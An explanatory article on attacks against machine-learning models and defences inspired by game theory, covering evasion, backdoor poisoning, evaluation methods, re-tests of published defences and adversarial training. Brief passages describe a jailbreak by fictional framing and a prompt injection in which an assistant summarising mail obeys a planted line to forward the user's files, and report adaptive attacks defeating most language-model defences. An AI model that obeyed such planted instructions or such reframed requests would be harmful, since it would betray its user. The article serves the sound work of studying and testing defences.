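# Game-theoretic and immune-system-inspired defences for machine-learning models under attack

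## What are these defences up against, and what counts as success?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. Models learn their behaviour from data, such as old mail for a spam filter, labelled photographs for an image classifier, or a very large body of text for a chatbot. An attacker can therefore target either the data from which a model learns or the inputs it later receives. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences since the early 2010s, and most of those that outsiders have re-tested proved much weaker than their inventors had reported. Judging a new defence, whatever field inspired it, has to start with the attacks and how people measure them.

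### Four kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. Spammers, for example, reword a message until the filter lets it through. At a 2018 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), Joysula Rao of IBM described attackers who already used machine learning to write such messages. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. In images, the change can be too small to see, so a classifier might label a picture "toaster" when a person still sees a cat. Physical objects can also fool a model. Anish Athalye of MIT showed the same workshop a three-dimensional object whose altered surface texture made a classifier misidentify it from every angle.

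A poisoning attack comes earlier, in the training data. Suppose an attacker slips photographs of stop signs into a training set, each with a yellow sticker on the sign and the label "speed limit". The model learns to classify ordinary stop signs correctly but to mistake any with the sticker for speed limit signs. Specialists call this a backdoor. Rao pointed out that it is hard to catch because the model does well on the standard validation samples, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal it.

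Language models introduced two more kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse. For example, a user whose question about poisons was refused might ask again, presenting the request as a scene for a novel. Prompt injection places instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. A user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and the assistant might obey a line in one message ordering it to forward the user's files to a stranger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user acts against the wishes of the model's designer, from prompt injection, in which an outsider acts against the user.

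### What the attacker knows, and how much may change

A white-box attacker has access to the model's architecture, its parameters, and the gradients that show how its output changes with its input. A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the results, which may include a score for each possible answer or just the answer itself. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds inputs that fool a substitute model and tries them on the target. Transfer attacks take little effort, and surviving them proves little. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they would usually fail to disprove a false claim of 40 per cent accuracy under attack.

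Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which security engineers have followed since the nineteenth century, the defender keeps only something small secret, such as a key, and assumes that the attacker knows the rest of the system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning and sets two conditions for any secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh randomness for every input meets both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output fails the second, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

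The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. For images, researchers usually set it per pixel. Digital pictures store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight steps. Other budgets limit the overall distance between the original and altered images, or the number of pixels that may change. A robustness figure can't be interpreted without its budget, and the budget must be small enough that the correct label doesn't change. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined was claimed to be over 75 per cent accurate on handwritten digits after changes to 55 pixels. A year later, other researchers showed that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

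Real attackers don't have to keep to this limit. A malware author can rewrite as much of a program as he likes as long as it still does its damage, and a prompt has no obvious equivalent of eight steps per pixel. Carlini and colleagues concede that the pixel budget is a highly limited model of real threats, but they defend its use by arguing that a system that fails even under this restriction will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. The budget is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but withstanding attacks within it is weak evidence that a system is safe.

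Two older fields, game theory and immunology, seemed to offer help. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what somebody else decides. Defences based on it treat attacker and defender as players who anticipate each other. A defender who has worked out the attacker's best reply in advance, and has chosen the model that does least badly against it, should not be surprised by an attack. Defences based on immunology use artificial immune systems, which are algorithms modelled on a mechanism the body uses to tell its own cells from foreign matter and learn to bind the intruder. Some of these algorithms make detectors at random and discard every one that matches normal data (negative selection). Others copy and mutate the most promising detectors until they fit a target more closely (affinity maturation). Because a body can fight off germs it has never met, a defence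 that knew only what normal inputs look like might also work without a catalogue of attacks. Both approaches are meant to protect against attacks nobody has tried yet, which is also the hardest kind of protection to test.

### How researchers keep score

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ greatly. Croce and Hein (2020) re-measured dozens of published classifiers in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. One had a clean accuracy of 93.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 but a robust accuracy of zero at a budget of 8/255. Another, which Madry and colleagues had trained on attacked inputs in 2018 (a method called adversarial training), had a lower clean accuracy of 87.1 per cent but a robust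 accuracy of 44.0 per cent.

Some defences only try to detect attacked inputs so that the system can reject them. Their detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that they flag, and their false-alarm rate, which many papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that they flag. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags every input catches every attack. Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when attacks are rare. If a detector catches every attack and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 10,000 inputs that include ten attacks will produce about 510 alarms, of which about 500 will be false.

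Papers on language models mostly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A lower rate is better for the defender.

### Why a fixed attack gives only an upper bound

What a defender wants to know is how the model does against the worst input that the budget allows, and nobody can try them all. Write f for the model, x for an input whose correct label is y, and a(x) for the version of x that one particular attack produces within the budget. Then:

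(share of inputs with f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x) ≤ (share of inputs with f(a(x)) = y)

The left side is the true robustness, and the right side is what an experiment measures. Since a(x) is only one of the permitted x′, an attack can miss failures, but any failure it finds is real. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the true robustness, and a high score can come from either a strong defence or a weak attack.

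More ordinary testing does not close the gap. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but someone who searches for one deliberately may find it. A mathematical proof can help by setting a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. For one classifier of handwritten digits, a proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32 per cent, and Croce and Hein could not push it below 93.96 per cent, so the true figure lies within a range of less than one percentage point. Such tight bounds are rare, and Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that provable methods were not yet competitive on CIFAR-10 at the larger budgets.

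For everything else, the score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, and each team used to choose and tune its own. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three use the model's gradients and one only sends queries. The settings and scoring are also fixed, so nobody tunes anything for the defence being tested, and an input counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. They ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, mostly from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. One classifier of handwritten digits fell from 64.25 per cent to zero. Nine further models that did use randomness also all scored lower.

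Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as the minimum test a new defence should pass, and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defended models by 2022, also treats it as a minimum, listing each model's "best known" accuracy beside its accuracy under AutoAttack (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

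A defence's robust accuracy can fall far below the reported figure when it is tested with stronger attacks. One version of a defence called k-Winners-Take-All had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent, which AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, reduced to 18.5 per cent. One of the four had no effect on its own, which is a fair argument for using several. Tramèr and colleagues designed an adaptive attack, meaning one that uses knowledge of the defence it targets, and reduced another version's robust accuracy from a reported 50.0 per cent to 0.16 per cent. Three studies have used adaptive attacks to re-test whole groups of published defences.

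### Three rounds of re-testing

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences. All nine had been presented, without formal proof, as robust to white-box attacks. They excluded two defences with provable claims and one presented as secure only against black-box attacks. Keeping to the attack budget and assumptions in each paper, they defeated six of the nine completely and a seventh in part.

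A method that re-encodes pixel values fell from a reported accuracy of 50 per cent on CIFAR-10 to zero. A set of image transformations, tested on the much larger ImageNet collection, fell from over 60 per cent to zero. Random resizing and padding, also on ImageNet, fell from 32.8 per cent to zero, and a scheme that cleans up each picture with a generative model fell from 46 per cent to 9. The partial success was a similar clean-up scheme for handwritten digits, which kept 55 per cent accuracy. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training, though the originally claimed accuracy of one was only about 16 per cent.

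When the pixel re-encoding was combined with adversarial training, the originally reported accuracy under attack was 80 per cent, but Athalye and colleagues measured 30 per cent. Adversarial training alone reached 47 per cent under the same attack budget, so adding the re-encoding had made the model easier to attack, even though the original figure made it look almost twice as strong.

By 2020 habits had improved, and nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test by its own authors. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether those tests were any good. They picked 13 defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), choosing each because it illustrated a distinct idea, and they published the outcome for every one they had picked. They got past all 13. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255 except where the table gives another:

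| Defence | In the authors' own tests | On re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (several models voting) | 57% accuracy | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, without adversarial training | about 35% accuracy | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% accuracy at 5% false alarms | 37% |
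| The Odds are Odd (a detector) | 71.4% detection | 0% |

The figures well above zero need careful reading. The network behind Mixup inference scores 42.5 per cent without Mixup, so the 43.9 per cent with it means the defence added almost nothing. The 37 per cent for asymmetrical training reflects real protection, though less than ordinary adversarial training gives. Tramèr and colleagues say that a failed evaluation does not make the underlying idea worthless. They could not reduce the score of the bare network inside ME-Net below 10 per cent, which surprised them because nobody had trained it on attacks. In all but one case, the original authors agreed that the new attacks worked, and in that one case they never replied.

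The team chose the 13 defences to illustrate ideas rather than at random, so 13 failures out of 13 is not a failure rate for the whole field. The nine from ICLR are closer to a census, but only of one conference in one year.

When researchers began defending language models, they tested their defences less rigorously than earlier work had. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, observed in October 2025 that most teams used fixed lists of known malicious prompts or ran off-the-shelf automated attacks with little computing power. They selected 12 recent defences to cover the main techniques. Three rely on the wording of the prompt, three on extra training, four on a separate filter that screens inputs or outputs, and two on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for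 most of the 12.

Adaptive attacks raised the success rate above 90 per cent against most of the defences. Two of the prompt-wording defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, let through as little as 1 per cent of the attacks on a benchmark's fixed list but over 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. The rate against MetaSecAlign, which relies on extra training, rose from 2 per cent to 96, and the rate against Circuit Breakers, another trained defence, reached 100. Three of the four filters had rates above 90 per cent. The fourth, PIGuard, had the lowest rate of the whole group, at 71 per cent. Data Sentinel failed in every case, although its designers had fine-tuned it with a minimax objective from game theory and had reported almost no missed attacks.

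Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. On a subset of tasks where the team could compare the two approaches, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Even the adaptive figures therefore give only an upper bound on how safe the defences are. The figures also cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because each was tested on the benchmark from its own paper, and they apply to the 2025 models the team used.

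The three studies cover 34 defences. None is immune-inspired, and only a handful use anything from game theory, mostly some form of adversarial training. The studies are therefore not enough to establish whether immune-inspired or game-theoretic defences work. They do provide good reason to discount any robustness figure based on a fixed attack chosen by the defence's own inventors, and some practical guidance on which figures to trust more.

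### Four questions for a defence paper

- **Did the testers attack the whole defence?** A common shortcut is to prepare attacks against the bare classifier and then see whether the complete system withstands them. The inventors of a defence that compresses each image before classifying it did this and saw good results. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked classifier and compression together, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, against 15 for a model with no defence.

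- **Did the attacker know about it?** MELON, one of the two language-model defences built on a secret, let through 76 per cent of attacks by an automated attacker with no knowledge of how it works. With full knowledge the figure was 95.

- **Did a stronger attack do at least as much damage as a weaker one?** If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or a much larger budget barely lowers the score, the attack is malfunctioning and the score says little about the defence. The error-correcting defence in the table had a reported accuracy of nearly 40 per cent at ε = 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey, after which no ten-class model can be right more than about one time in ten. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of this sort. A clean result on all five is still no proof, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation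 Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, caution, because some defences that merely confuse the attack show none of them.

- **Have outsiders repeated the test?** They need working code to do so, and a leaderboard entry or an independent attack paper is worth more than another table from the inventors. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) gathers 46 image defences that others can reproduce, and calls this the largest such collection. That is a small fraction of what researchers have published.

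## How is the contest between attacker and defender written as a game?

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. In most of the games that follow, a defender chooses a model and an attacker chooses how to alter its inputs, though researchers also model poisoning as a game. The attacker's payoff may be the share of images a classifier gets wrong, or the money a spammer earns minus the effort of rewriting messages. Researchers have to specify what the attacker wants, can do and knows, and critics of these models mostly object to one of those three assumptions.

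### Who moves first

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Robust accuracy fits this well, since every image the attacker causes the model to misclassify is an equal loss for the defender. Spam filtering fits less well, because blocking a legitimate email from a bank hurts the defender but doesn't help the spammer, who wants sales.

Write u_D(d, a) for the defender's payoff when she plays d and the attacker plays a, and u_A(d, a) for his. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (d*, a*) from which neither player gains by changing alone:

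u_D(d*, a*) ≥ u_D(d, a*) for every d, and u_A(d*, a*) ≥ u_A(d*, a) for every a

A Nash equilibrium is the usual solution when neither player sees the other's choice before choosing. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other sees that choice before responding. A defender who leads works out the attacker's best reply a*(d) to each model d she might release, then picks the d that maximises her payoff u_D(d, a*(d)).

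A player who always takes the same action is using a pure strategy. A player using a mixed strategy picks at random among several actions with fixed probabilities, and the strategy's payoff is the average over the possible outcomes. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whatever action one player chooses, the other's best reply makes the first want to switch. If players can use mixed strategies, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium.

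The type of game depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has seen the model before he attacks, so he is a Stackelberg follower. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) treats a transfer attacker, who has not seen the model, as moving at the same time as the defender. It classes a black-box attacker as a follower because he learns about the model from his queries, whereas *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) models black-box attacks as simultaneous games. The order of play matters because, in a zero-sum game, moving second can help the attacker and never hurts him.

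### A game with four outcomes

Fenaux and colleagues asked whether a defender harms herself by disclosing that she has defended her model. In their game, she chooses between an undefended image classifier and a defended one. The attacker can't access her model, so he prepares his attack images on a substitute and chooses whether that substitute is defended.

The payoffs come from running nine published attacks on 181 models, 18 as substitutes and 163 as targets. The models classified either CIFAR-10 pictures, with an attack budget of 8/255, or ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 4/255. The defended models came from RobustBench. On average, the attacker did best when the substitute matched the target. VNI-FGSM, a gradient-based method and one of the stronger attacks, raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 3.40 percentage points when prepared on undefended substitutes and by 17.19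 points when prepared on a defended one.

For the same attack on ImageNet, these are the average percentages of images that the target got wrong:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended substitute | 34.84 | 36.41 |

The numbers are the attacker's payoffs, which the defender wants to keep low. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the equilibrium must be mixed. If both players use defended models, the attacker gets 36.41, and the defender can cut that to 34.84 by switching to an undefended model. The attacker then switches to an undefended substitute, which raises the payoff to 58.16. The defender goes back to a defended model, which cuts it to 30.01, and the attacker goes back to a defended substitute, which returns it to 36.41.

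Let p be the probability that the attacker uses the undefended substitute. If one of the defender's two models then gave him a lower average than the other, she would always use it, and he would want to change his own choice in reply. At equilibrium p must make the two averages equal:

58.16p + 34.84(1 − p) = 30.01p + 36.41(1 − p)

28.15p = 1.57(1 − p)

p = 1.57 / 29.72 = 0.0528

The defender's probability q of using the undefended model must leave the attacker indifferent between his substitutes in the same way:

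58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

23.32q = 6.40(1 − q)

q = 6.40 / 29.72 = 0.2153

So the attacker uses the undefended substitute 5.28 per cent of the time, and the defender uses the undefended model 21.53 per cent of the time. Putting q back into the right-hand side gives the value of the game, 34.84 × 0.2153 + 36.41 × 0.7847 = 36.07 per cent.

If the defender must reveal one fixed choice before the attacker moves, she chooses the defended model, because it gives him 36.41 and an undefended one gives him 58.16. Revealing which model she is running raises his payoff by 0.34 of a percentage point, from 36.07. She could publish the odds of each model without raising his payoff, because both substitutes give him 36.07 when the chance of an undefended model is 21.53 per cent. That is consistent with Kerckhoffs' principle, since the method is public and only the draw is secret.

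On CIFAR-10, the same attack produces a game with a pure equilibrium. A defended target does better than an undefended one against either substitute (15.68 versus 85.55, and 29.47 versus 29.82), so the defender always uses a defended target and loses nothing by disclosing that choice.

### What a third of a point can support

Fenaux and colleagues solved this game for each of the nine attacks on both sets of images. Disclosure left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and no worse off in the other seven. They conclude that transparency can conflict with security, and present the result as a sign of a more general trade-off.

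The count of 11 out of 18 is weaker evidence than it looks. A defender who discloses has to commit to a single model, and as Fenaux and colleagues point out, that restriction can never leave her better off, so no case could have favoured disclosure. The count is only the number of payoff tables with a mixed equilibrium, and whether a table has one can depend on small differences. In the ImageNet game, it depends on the 1.57-point difference between 34.84 and 36.41. Fenaux and colleagues give no confidence intervals, their defended ImageNet column averages only 17 target models, and 0.34 of a point is 17 images in a test set of 5,000.

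Those 1.57 points also reflect differences in clean accuracy more than robustness. Before any attack, the undefended ImageNet models get 24.22 per cent of images wrong and the defended ones 28.34. An attack prepared on the defended substitute adds 10.62 points to the undefended models' error and 8.07 to the defended models'. The defended models resist the attack better but still end with a higher error rate because theirs was higher to begin with. If the payoff counted only the errors that the attack adds, the defender would always use a defended model and could announce that choice without losing anything.

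The effect shrinks further if the attacker can choose among all nine methods, as a real one would. The defender then loses nothing from disclosure on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

An effect of this size supports the claim that, for some measured payoffs, an attacker gains slightly from learning whether a model has been defended. It is a poor reason for a company to keep its defences secret. Against an attacker who plays well, secrecy helps the defender only if she also runs an undefended model part of the time.

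A much larger effect in the study came from letting the attacker choose defended as well as undefended substitutes for preparing transfer attacks. Earlier benchmarks had included only attacks prepared on undefended ones. The wider choice raised the error rate at equilibrium by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 points on ImageNet. Defended models had looked safer against transfer attacks than they were, again because the attacks used to test them were weak.

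### Spam filters as games

Two choices for each player make a game that anyone can solve on paper. The spam filters with which this line of research began offered far more. Rios Insua and colleagues trace the field's reliance on game theory to Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, who started from naive Bayes, then the standard kind of spam filter. It gives each word a score according to how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and flags the message if the total is too high:

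flag x if Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)] > threshold

The spammer pays a price for each word he changes and earns a fixed amount if the message gets through. His best strategy is to find the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than he would earn. The filter's best reply takes the disguise into account. For every incoming message x′, it works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

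P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The spammer responds to an ordinary filter, and the filter responds to that spammer. This pair of moves is not a Nash equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues state that an equilibrium always exists in a simplified version of the game, where each disguise either costs one unit or is impossible, but finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message. In the general game, the number of available actions is doubly exponential in the number of features. They therefore settled for one move by each side.

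The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. A spammer who could add up to 20 words to each message got all 481 past the ordinary filter, but only 93 past the adversary-aware one. The adversary-aware filter also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary one blocked two. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

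These are large gains against a spammer who was still attacking the old filter. The model assumes he doesn't know the filter anticipates him, so the experiment tests a fixed attack, not an adaptive one. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest for more rounds, with the spammer learning a naive Bayes copy of each new filter. The aware filter beat the plain one in every round, but the game never settled. The spammer padded his messages with innocent-looking words, the retrained filter stopped treating those words as innocent, and he dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again and he went back to using them. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values as this cycle repeated.

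*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) makes the filter's owner the leader and the sender the follower. For each candidate filter, the owner works out how the sender would best rewrite his mail, then picks the filter that performs best against the rewritten mail. Such nested optimisation problems are hard to solve, and Rios Insua and colleagues note that Brückner and Scheffer kept to simple classes of model that have an analytical solution.

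A follower in that game knows the filter completely. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, consider this too pessimistic for email, since providers don't publish full documentation of their security measures. In their game both sides move at once, and it need not be zero-sum. If w is the filter's list of weights, xᵢ an original message written as a list of numbers, and x′ᵢ the rewritten version, the two players try to minimise these costs:

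filter: Σ cᵢ · loss(w·x′ᵢ, true label) + ρ_F · ½‖w‖²

sender: Σ kᵢ · loss(w·x′ᵢ, "legitimate") + ρ_S · (1/n) Σ ½‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The first term in each line penalises that player for unfavourable verdicts, and cᵢ and kᵢ set how much each message matters to each side. The second term penalises the filter for large weights and the sender for moving his messages far from what he wanted to say.

The authors wanted conditions under which this game has exactly one equilibrium. With two, each player might prepare for a different one, and the resulting combination can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had already published such conditions, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The 2012 paper replaces it. At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and smooth, the penalties are strongly convex, and the players choose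 from bounded, closed and convex sets. There is only one if, in addition:

- the two players' losses have the same curvature;
- ρ_F and ρ_S are large enough when multiplied together;
- either both players weight each message equally, or the cost of rewriting one message doesn't depend on how the sender rewrites the others.

In the logistic regression version, when every message counts equally, the second condition is ρ_F × ρ_S ≥ 1, so the filter has to limit its weights more strictly when the sender can rewrite his mail more easily.

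Brückner and colleagues experimented on four email archives of 75,496 to 169,612 messages. To check the theorem, they repeatedly drew 400 messages and solved the game from different random starting points. Whenever the condition held, every run reached the same equilibrium. The runs still agreed when the product was too small by a factor of up to four, but at a factor of eight or sixteen, some failed to converge or moved towards different equilibria. The condition is therefore sufficient and somewhat stricter than necessary on these data. The experiment confirms that the algorithm finds the equilibrium but does not show whether spammers play it.

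### Known payoffs, a rational attacker, a complete list

A second experiment by Brückner and colleagues suggests that the sender's payoffs are hard to estimate, although the game assumes that each player knows the other's. They trained on the oldest 2,000 messages in each of four archives and used the next 2,000 to tune the game's settings, hoping that these would show how senders had adapted. The parameter ρ_S, which represents the sender's reluctance to rewrite his mail, made almost no difference to the filter's score on those messages. Brückner and colleagues concluded that ρ_S is difficult to estimate without labelled future mail or some other knowledge of the sender, and they fixed it at one value for all four archives. Dalvi and colleagues had stipulated their spammer's payoffs, at 20 units for a delivered message less one unit for each added word.

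Payoffs can also be wrong when every number in them is accurate. The ImageNet table assumes that the attacker alters every image. If he alters only a share s of them, then against an undefended substitute the undefended model makes fewer errors in total whenever

24.22 + 33.94s < 28.34 + 1.67s

which holds for s below about 0.128. Against the defended substitute it makes fewer errors at any s. On these averages, a defender who expects attacks on fewer than one image in eight, and who minds all errors equally, should not use a defended model at all.

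In zero-sum games, the defender need not assume that the attacker is rational. Dalvi and colleagues object that an equilibrium assumes optimal play by the opponent, and that standard game theory gives no guidance when he plays badly. But a defender who mixes her two ImageNet models in the equilibrium proportions holds the attacker to an average of 36.07 per cent whichever substitute he uses. She needs to know her own losses but not his motives. In games that are not zero-sum, such as the 2012 spam game, she has no such guarantee, and her equilibrium strategy may serve her badly if she has misjudged the sender's costs. To get the zero-sum guarantee, she has to prepare for an opponent who wants to do her as much harm as possible, which Brückner and colleagues regard as overly pessimistic when a fraudster only wants money.

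An incomplete list of actions undermines even the zero-sum guarantee. The 36.07 per cent covers an attacker who uses VNI-FGSM and nothing else. Another of the nine attacks, OPS, prepared on undefended substitutes, gets 67.96 per cent of images past undefended ImageNet models and 32.01 past defended ones. Against a defender who mixes as before, it earns

67.96 × 0.2153 + 32.01 × 0.7847 = 39.75

If the defender had always used a defended model, none of the nine attacks in the main games would have earned the attacker more than 36.41. The mix that lowered her loss by a third of a point against one attack raises it by more than three points against an attacker with one more option. Adding OPS to the payoff table and solving the game again corrects this and lowers her use of the undefended model to 11.73 per cent, but only until somebody invents a tenth attack. The game also leaves out perturbations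 larger than its budget and other actions, such as a spammer putting his text into a picture.

### Beliefs in place of common knowledge

Rios Insua and colleagues make the most systematic objection to these models, which is that game theory's usual assumption of common knowledge is doubtful in security, where opponents conceal what they want and what they know. Common knowledge means that each player knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The economist John Harsanyi's games of incomplete information allow each player to be unsure what type of opponent he faces, but they still require both players to start from the same probabilities for the possible types, and to know that they do.

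Adversarial risk analysis, the alternative that Rios Insua and colleagues propose, advises the defender alone. She writes down the attacker's decision as she thinks he sees it, with his goals, his knowledge and his abilities. Wherever she is unsure of a number, she puts a probability distribution. She then simulates many attackers drawn from those distributions and computes each one's best attack against a defence d. The share of simulated attackers who choose attack a becomes her forecast, p(a | d), and she picks the defence with the best average result:

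d* = the d that maximises Σ u_D(d, a) · p(a | d), summed over all attacks a

In the ImageNet game, a defender who reasons this way has no need to randomise. She should always run the defended model if she believes that more than 5.28 per cent of attackers use undefended substitutes, and always run the undefended one if she believes that fewer do. The first belief looks reasonable, given how many published attacks use undefended substitutes. But she gives up the guarantee. Suppose she puts the share at 2 per cent and runs the undefended model. She expects an error rate of 35.31 per cent, but if all the attackers turn out to use undefended substitutes, the rate is 58.16 per cent.

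Rios Insua and colleagues illustrate the method with a public set of spam data and an attacker who may add one innocent-looking word to each spam message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter was 88.6 per cent accurate on clean mail and 76.1 per cent on attacked mail. Their filter was 91.9 per cent accurate under attack and missed 17.7 per cent of the spam, compared with 50 per cent for the ordinary filter. (They also report that the ordinary filter blocked 68 per cent of legitimate mail. This must be a misprint, probably for 6.8, because a filter with that error rate could not have been 88.6 per cent accurate.) The comparison shows that anticipating an attacker works better than ignoring him, as Dalvi and colleagues had found 16 years earlier. It includes no filter built on an equilibrium, so it leaves open whether uncertain beliefs about the attacker work better than assumed knowledge. The defender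 also knew what kind of attack to expect, so the problem of the incomplete list remains.

The method requires somebody to supply the distributions, and data may be of little help, since even a single number for the sender in the 2012 spam game was difficult to estimate. When both players move at once, the attacker's best choice depends on what he expects the defender to do, so she needs beliefs about his beliefs about her, then about what he thinks she believes, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues stop this regress at the level where she has no more information, and use a deliberately uninformative distribution there. Simulating the attackers and then optimising the defence can also take a lot of computation. Their spam filter also needs an explicit probability for each message given that it is spam or legitimate, so it can use naive Bayes but not a classifier trained only to tell the two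 classes apart.

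## Does training against a simulated worst-case attacker make a model robust?

Adversarial training treats image classification as a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits to a neural network and the attacker replies by altering the images. The defender could work out that reply by algebra for Brückner and Scheffer's simple spam filters, but she can't for a neural network. Instead, she simulates an attacker during training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly.

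Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single expression:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image with correct label y, and δ the attacker's change to it. The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over images. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss (the inner problem), and the defender chooses θ to minimise the average of that maximum (the outer problem). If the whole expression is close to zero, hardly any image has a permitted change that fools the network, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. But nobody knows how to compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network.

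### One training step, with numbers

The simplest approximation is a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Take a classifier with two features that computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Let w = (2, −1), and let x = (0.6, 0.5) be a point whose correct label is yes. The score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the classifier is right. The attacker may move each feature by up to 0.3. He lowers the feature with the positive weight and raises the one with the negative weight:

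x′ = (0.6 − 0.3, 0.5 + 0.3) = (0.3, 0.8)

score = 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2

The classifier now answers no. The defender trains on x′ with the label yes. If she uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), and a learning rate of 1, each weight changes by the matching feature times 1/(1 + e^(score)), which is 0.55 here:

w = (2 + 0.55 × 0.3, −1 + 0.55 × 0.8) = (2.165, −0.56)

The original point now scores 1.02. The worst attack lowers that by 0.3 × (2.165 + 0.56) = 0.82, which leaves 0.20, so the answer is still yes. An ordinary training step on the unaltered point would have raised its score to 0.90 and left its score under the worst attack just below zero.

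One step is enough for a linear classifier because its gradient points the same way everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes from place to place, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The clip operation takes any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value and puts it back at the edge of the permitted range. A training step then goes as follows:

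1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Apply PGD to each image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images, this time with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to reduce it.
4. Discard the attacked images and start again with the next batch, since the network has changed and the old attacks are out of date.

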